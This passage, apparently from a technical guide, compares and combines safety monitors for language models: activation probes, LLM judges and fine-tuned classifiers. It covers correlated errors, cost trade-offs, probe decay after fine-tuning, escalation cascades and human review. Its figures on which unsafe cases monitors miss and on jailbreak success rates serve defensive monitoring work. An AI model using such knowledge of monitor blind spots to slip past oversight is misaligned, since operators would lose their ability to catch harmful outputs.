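The calculation searches for a hidden yes-or-no property that accounts for all the agreement between the two sets of verdicts. Here the judge's verdict is such a property, so the calculation treats it as the truth. This makes both evaluators look better than they are, and the error can't be detected from the data because the fit is perfect.

Partial imitation has a smaller effect in the same direction. In the adjudicated example, both evaluators missed an estimated 10 unsafe cases, compared with about 25 × 10 / 57 = 4.4 if their errors had been independent. If a second population had the same pattern of errors, the Hui–Walter model would estimate the judge's TPR as 0.85 instead of 0.80 and the probe's as 0.70 instead of 0.66.

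With three or more raters, a single population can be enough. The best-known method is the one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It begins with a rough guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. From those rates it calculates the probability that each case is unsafe, re-estimates the error rates with these probabilities as weights, and repeats until the numbers settle. For a case that raters 1 and 2 flag and rater 3 passes, with π for the base rate,

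P(unsafe) = π × TPR₁ × TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₃) / [π × TPR₁ × TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₃) + (1 − π) × FPR₁ × FPR₂ × (1 − FPR₃)]

Independence matters just as much here. Suppose the raters are a judge, a probe and a guard model, each with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and 10% of cases are unsafe. If the judge and the probe flag a case and the guard model passes it, the formula gives an 86% chance that the case is unsafe. But if the probe copies the judge, its flag adds no information, and the correct figure is 27%. Running the same judge several times doesn't add independent raters either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) develops a model for such correlated judgments.

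Evaluators other than probes trained on a judge can also share an LLM judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with cheaper "decision models", which its subtitle describes as "Wrong in the Same Places".

Medical researchers deal with dependence between tests by adding terms for it to their models. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used four tests for an infection of sheep and goats. Two tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers allowed them to agree more often than independence would predict. The same approach with a probe, a judge and two other raters would add two unknowns, one for unsafe cases and one for safe cases, for a total of 11 unknowns to estimate from 15 numbers. However, *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*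 cautions that the estimates always depend to some extent on the model chosen. A few hundred adjudicated cases are better evidence than any of these models, and can also show whether a model's assumptions hold.

### How the choice depends on the use

If the purpose is to count unsafe cases, the less accurate evaluator may do just as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the share of cases a judge marks is generally a biased estimate of the true share. But anyone who knows the error rates can undo the bias by turning round the formula for the flag rate:

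base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In a new batch with 5% unsafe cases, the judge from the adjudicated example would flag 5.9% and the probe 6.8%. The correction brings both estimates to 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, using a TPR and FPR estimated from a small human-labelled set. The correction works only if the error rates are the same in the new batch, and it does not identify which cases are unsafe.

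If each verdict leads to an action, the choice depends on what the errors cost. At the thresholds in the adjudicated example, the judge makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it wins at any prices for misses and false alarms. But the probe's threshold can move. Suppose a lower one would cut its misses from 35 to 10 and raise its false alarms from 33 to 165, roughly what the normal model used earlier for AUC predicts. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit, the costs per 1,000 cases are:

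| Evaluator | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 18 | 118 | 1,018 |
| Probe, current threshold | 35 | 33 | 208 | 1,783 |
| Probe, lower threshold | 10 | 165 | 215 | 665 |

The judge has the lowest total weighted error when a miss counts as much as 5 false alarms, and the low-threshold probe has the lowest when a miss counts as much as 50. Their ranking reverses at 14.7, because the probe has 10 fewer misses than the judge but 147 more false alarms.

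That break-even point also depends on the base rate. In general, an evaluator with the higher TPR and the higher FPR is worth choosing when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − π)(difference in FPR) / [π × (difference in TPR)]

With the same error rates but only 1% of cases unsafe, a miss would have to be about 165 times as harmful as a false alarm for the low-threshold probe to be the better choice. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon might be that harmful, but missing a rude message wouldn't be.

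This comparison is fair only if the judge's threshold is fixed. If the judge returns a graded score, its threshold could be lowered to flag more cases, and it might then beat the probe under both error weightings. The judge's default balance between sensitivity and specificity is worth checking either way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NPCBench*, a benchmark for cancer care, that LLM judges had lopsided sensitivity and specificity when compared with physicians.

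Running costs can also reverse the ranking. When a miss costs 5 units, the judge saves 90 units per 1,000 cases compared with the probe at its current threshold. Running the judge cancels that saving if each call costs more than 0.09 units.

### Rechecking a probe after the model changes

Even a well-founded choice of evaluator can become outdated, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one version of the monitored model and developers change their models often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes.

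Some of the updates quantized the model, storing its weights less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample. In the study, a large drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and a failure is an AUC below 0.70.

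| Update | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The type of probe mattered nearly as much. Across all updates, there was a large drop in 57% of the combinations for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe trained on safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest.

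AUC understates the damage at strict thresholds. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUC was 0.014, but the median TPR at 1% FPR fell by 12 percentage points. The TPR figure is noisy because most of the test sets have about 150 negatives, so a 1% FPR is one or two false positives. Measuring TPR at a fixed FPR also means choosing a new threshold after the update, so a probe that keeps its old threshold could do worse.

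The information a probe uses usually remains in the model after fine-tuning. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the converted activations. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and this method recovered at least half of the lost AUC in all of them, which was a fairly low threshold for success. However, the probes for harmful requests and personal information returned to about their original AUCs.

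Results from two models of at most 7 billion parameters can't establish how often probes on frontier models lose accuracy after the model changes, but they are a good reason to recheck a probe after any fine-tuning and to spot-check it after quantization. If the labels in the adjudicated sample describe fixed texts, the operator can do this with little extra work by running the same texts through the updated model and recalculating the probe's TPR and FPR at its existing threshold, keeping each case's original weight. A judge that reads only the text doesn't need rechecking when the monitored model's activations shift, but it does when the judge's provider replaces the model behind it.

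## Using both evaluators: averaging, escalation and review

If a probe and a judge make different mistakes, combining them can give better verdicts than the more accurate one gives alone, often at a small fraction of the cost of running the judge on every case.

### Why different mistakes help

Suppose a probe and a judge score four conversations, and each flags anything above 0.5:

| Conversation | Reference label | Probe | Judge | Average |
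|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email that opens with an apology | unsafe | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Politely worded request to get into a colleague's account | unsafe | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Question about killing a computer process | safe | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Frank question about a drug's side effects | safe | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The probe and the judge each get two of the four wrong, but their average gets all four right. If a second judge with scores of 0.35, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.65 replaces the probe, the averages become 0.325, 0.875, 0.125 and 0.625, which produce the same two mistakes as the first judge alone.

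The first example is a lucky one, because every wrong score is closer to 0.5 than the right score it is averaged with. On real data, averaging fixes some verdicts and breaks others. The normal model used earlier for AUC gives the net effect. Let both evaluators have an AUC of 0.90, which puts the averages of the safe and unsafe cases d = 1.81 standard deviations apart. Let r be the correlation between the two evaluators' scores among cases with the same reference label. Averaging the scores leaves the distance d unchanged but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to √((1 + r)/2), so

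AUC of the average = Φ(d / √(1 + r))

| Correlation r | AUC of the average | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same mistakes) | 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 41% |
| 0 (unrelated mistakes) | 0.97 | 59% |

The gain is largest at the strict thresholds that monitoring requires. The calculation assumes two equally good evaluators. Adding a weak one can reduce performance, as the prompted 1B Gemma model did in McKenzie and colleagues' cascade.

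Averaging also needs graded scores. If the judge returns only a verdict, the operator can either require both evaluators to flag a case or accept a flag from either one. If each evaluator has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and their errors are independent, requiring both flags gives a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 1%. Accepting either flag gives a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 19%.

### Averaging a probe with a fine-tuned classifier

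The 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* reported that probes and text classifiers made uncorrelated errors, which was an early argument for combining them. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested the combination on Anthropic's models in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They used about 7,000 recorded conversations in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

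The study compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from an internal model about a third the size. With the 0.1% limit on refusals described in the opening section, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, which was less often than against the smaller classifier and slightly more often than against the Haiku one. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

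The researchers then combined pairs of classifiers by averaging their logits, the values z before the sigmoid function:

z = α z₁ + (1 − α) z₂

Averaging logits gives a confident score more influence than averaging the scores themselves does. Scores of 0.99 and 0.40 have an ordinary average of 0.70, but their average logit corresponds to a score of 0.89.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped the most attacks, substantially more than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers took more compute and helped only modestly. The researchers chose the averaging weight α on the test data, which would normally inflate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

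Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to rank correlation, which was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two external classifiers. Low correlation alone doesn't show that the probe contributed something useful, since adding random noise to a classifier's scores would also lower it. The improvement from averaging is better evidence, though part of it may be due to the probe outperforming the smaller classifier.

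None of these other classifiers was a prompted judge. A prompted judge might make mistakes that differ more from the probe's, but it might also be less accurate, so the gain may not be the same size.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange, and a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 also scores those whose probe score is above a threshold. For these escalated exchanges, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month starting in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged about one in 110 of those exchanges for refusal, or 0.05% of all traffic.

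An earlier version, which used a small fine-tuned classifier as its first stage, needed eight times as much compute. About 77% of that went to the first stage because it had to process everything. The version with the probe refused slightly more traffic, 0.05% compared with 0.036%. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier version. If the two were equally robust, about 1.7 would be expected in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is no evidence that the probe improved robustness, while the saving in compute is much better established.

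### A probe with a prompted judge

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with prompted Gemini judges to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their selected probe was an attention probe that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. It and Gemini 2.5 Flash had different weaknesses:

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
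| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Flags harmless short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.64% | 2.04% |

Their cascade has two thresholds. It uses the probe's verdict if the probe's score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and the judge's verdict otherwise. At its best setting, the cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly 1/50 of the cost. Escalating more cases than that increased the error, presumably because Flash began to replace correct probe verdicts with wrong ones. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost.

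The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes its lowest point somewhat optimistic. They don't regard this as a problem because they varied only one parameter.

### Which cases to escalate

Anthropic's system escalates high scores, and Google's escalates uncertain ones. The two rules leave different errors uncorrected.

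If only high-scoring cases go to the second stage, every flag is checked again, but unsafe cases with low scores are never reviewed. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95, 1% of cases are unsafe, and the probe escalates 5.5% of all cases. Under the normal model, about 75% of the unsafe cases reach the second stage, so the system misses at least about 25% of them.

Escalating only uncertain scores avoids running the judge on obvious positives, but it leaves the probe's confident false alarms uncorrected. For example, the probe gave the earlier question about killing a child process a score of 0.94, so a cascade that escalates only scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would flag it without running the judge. This matters most when unsafe cases are rare, because false alarms can then make up most of the high scores.

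Neither rule considers whether the second stage would do any better than the probe. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, trained a second probe to predict this. They call the costlier model the expert and define the value of consulting it as

v = expert's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

For example, the probe gave a harmless note about a wrist scan a high-stakes score of 0.05, so its probability for the correct label was 0.95. The expert's score was almost 1, so its probability for the correct label was almost 0 and v was about −0.95. Escalating by uncertainty would have replaced the probe's right answer with the expert's wrong one. On a conversation about damaging someone's car, the probe was confidently wrong and the expert was right, but the uncertainty rule kept the probe's answer. The second probe made the better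 choice in both cases.

The correct label is unknown during deployment, so the second probe estimates v from the monitored model's activations. It learns from labelled cases that both the first probe and the expert have scored. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system escalates the case and replaces the first probe's score with the expert's.

Pona and colleagues tested this on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, with probes on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared it with McKenzie and colleagues' uncertainty rule, which always sends a fixed share of cases to the expert. The table shows the advantage of the new method when up to 35% of cases could go to the expert:

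| Expert | Gain in AUC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, much better than the probe | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B, worse than the probe | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

The method could also use less than its full budget. When it was allowed to send 80% of cases to the weak expert, it sent only about 35%, while the fixed-share rule sent the full 80% and did worse. Averaging the scores, as the fixed-share rule does, halves the damage from a bad expert opinion but also halves the benefit of a good one, and the call still counts against the budget.

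The second probe's predictions had a rank correlation with the true values of only 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one. It also had an advantage over the uncertainty rule, because it was trained on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four datasets as the test, whereas the first probe was trained on synthetic conversations. Some of the gain may come from those labels, since McKenzie and colleagues improved their own probe with as few as 32 examples from the target dataset.

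A threshold that meets an operator's minimum accuracy on a small labelled sample may not meet it on new cases. Pona and colleagues chose thresholds this way for a target of 80% accuracy, using 500 random splits of the data, and the chosen threshold missed the target on new cases in 43.6% of the splits. Using a statistical test to choose the threshold reduced this to 5.6%, but that method escalated more cases and found no acceptable threshold in about a third of the splits.

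### Probes that predict the judge's mistakes

Cases can also be escalated from the judge to a stronger model or a person. This requires some sign that the judge's verdict is likely to be wrong. The judge's stated confidence could provide one, as could a probe on its activations. The probe requires access to the judge's internals, which commercial APIs usually don't provide.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on judges that reason before choosing the better of two responses. The probe takes the activations at the last token and estimates the probability ŷ that the verdict is right. Training minimises the Brier score, the average of (ŷ − y)², where y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

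The table gives the calibration error for a prompted Llama 70B judge. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Source of the confidence estimate | PPE Correctness (used in training) | JudgeBench (new) | RewardBench (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Share of ten sampled verdicts that agree | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
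| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe used about a tenth of the computation needed to sample ten verdicts. It did worse on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, because it underestimated how often the judges were right. Such underestimates waste reviewers' time, but they are safer than overconfidence when deciding what to review.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a probe puts the judge's worst mistakes first. *Auditing the Judge* tests the ranking directly, with three open models that check their own answers to maths problems. It compares a probe on the judge's attention heads (the components that combine information across tokens) with the judge's p(YES). When reviewers could check 5% of the answers, the probe found a larger share of the errors than p(YES) in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

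The largest gain was for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The model got 6.1% of them wrong. Choosing 5% for review by p(YES) found 26% of these errors, and choosing by the probe found 49%. The remaining error rate is

error rate after review = original error rate × (1 − share of errors found) / (1 − share reviewed)

so 4.7% of the unreviewed answers were wrong with p(YES) and 3.3% with the probe. But when the authors trained the probe on one maths dataset and tested it on another, it ranked errors worse than p(YES) in five of six tests. The numerical precision and maximum answer length had changed too, so the new problems may not be the only reason.

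*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found a larger gap between the accuracy of judges' verdicts and that of probes on their activations. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse of two answers looks better, the verdicts of 50 open models matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time on average. Probes on the same models' activations reached 84.6%. Much of that could come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores about 80%. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

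On LLMBar, the probes' confidence was also a better guide to when a judge should abstain than the judges' own confidence, which did worse than chance. But on a set of safety comparisons, the probes' accuracy was only 64.7%, against 60.8% for the judges' verdicts averaged over both answer orders. When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, probing their activations gave no advantage. Safety judges usually work this way, so these results don't show that a probe would reliably identify a safety judge's mistakes.

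### Disagreement as a trigger for human review

Disagreement between evaluators is a simpler trigger because it doesn't require access to the judge's internals. Lin tested such a rule on the depression interviews. After recalibrating the language-model raters with 40 labelled participants, Lin accepted the majority decision only if at least 80% of the raters agreed, and deferred all other cases.

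The consensus rule kept 71% of participants, and the majority's accuracy rose from 78% on everyone to 86% on those kept. Most of this gain came from dropping hard cases, since single raters' accuracy also rose, from 75% on everyone to 83% on the same retained participants. When each rater instead deferred its own closest calls, its accuracy on an equally large group was 82%, so the consensus rule selected participants only slightly better than one rater's own scores did.

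The rule deferred a far larger share of positives than negatives. It kept 82 of the 104 people who had screened negative but only 24 of the 45 who had screened positive. Among those it kept, the majority vote caught 56% of the positives, compared with 58% before anyone was deferred.

Whether deferral helps depends on what happens to the deferred people. If nobody assesses them, 21 of the 45 positives get no decision. If clinicians assess all 43 deferred people correctly, the share of positives caught rises from 58% to about 76%. The raters wrongly agreed that the other 24% or so were negative.

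The same calculation applies to the probe and judge in the previous section's adjudicated example. They disagreed on 80 of 1,000 cases, 35 of them unsafe, and both flagged another 60, 57 of them unsafe. If people correctly decide the 80 disagreements and the operator accepts the shared verdicts, the TPR is (57 + 35)/102 = 0.90 and the FPR is 3/898, or 0.3%, compared with 0.80 and 2.0% for the judge alone. Reviewing all 100 of the judge's flags instead would remove its false alarms, but it would take more work and leave the TPR at 0.80.

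This calculation assumes that both evaluators score everything. In a cascade that escalates only the probe's flags, the judge never scores the 40 cases that it alone would have flagged, including 25 unsafe ones. Human review of the remaining disagreements could then raise the TPR only to 0.66, the probe's TPR. Running the judge on a random sample of the cases that the probe passes would give an estimate of how many unsafe cases only the judge flags, but it would not reveal the estimated 10 unsafe cases that both evaluators pass.
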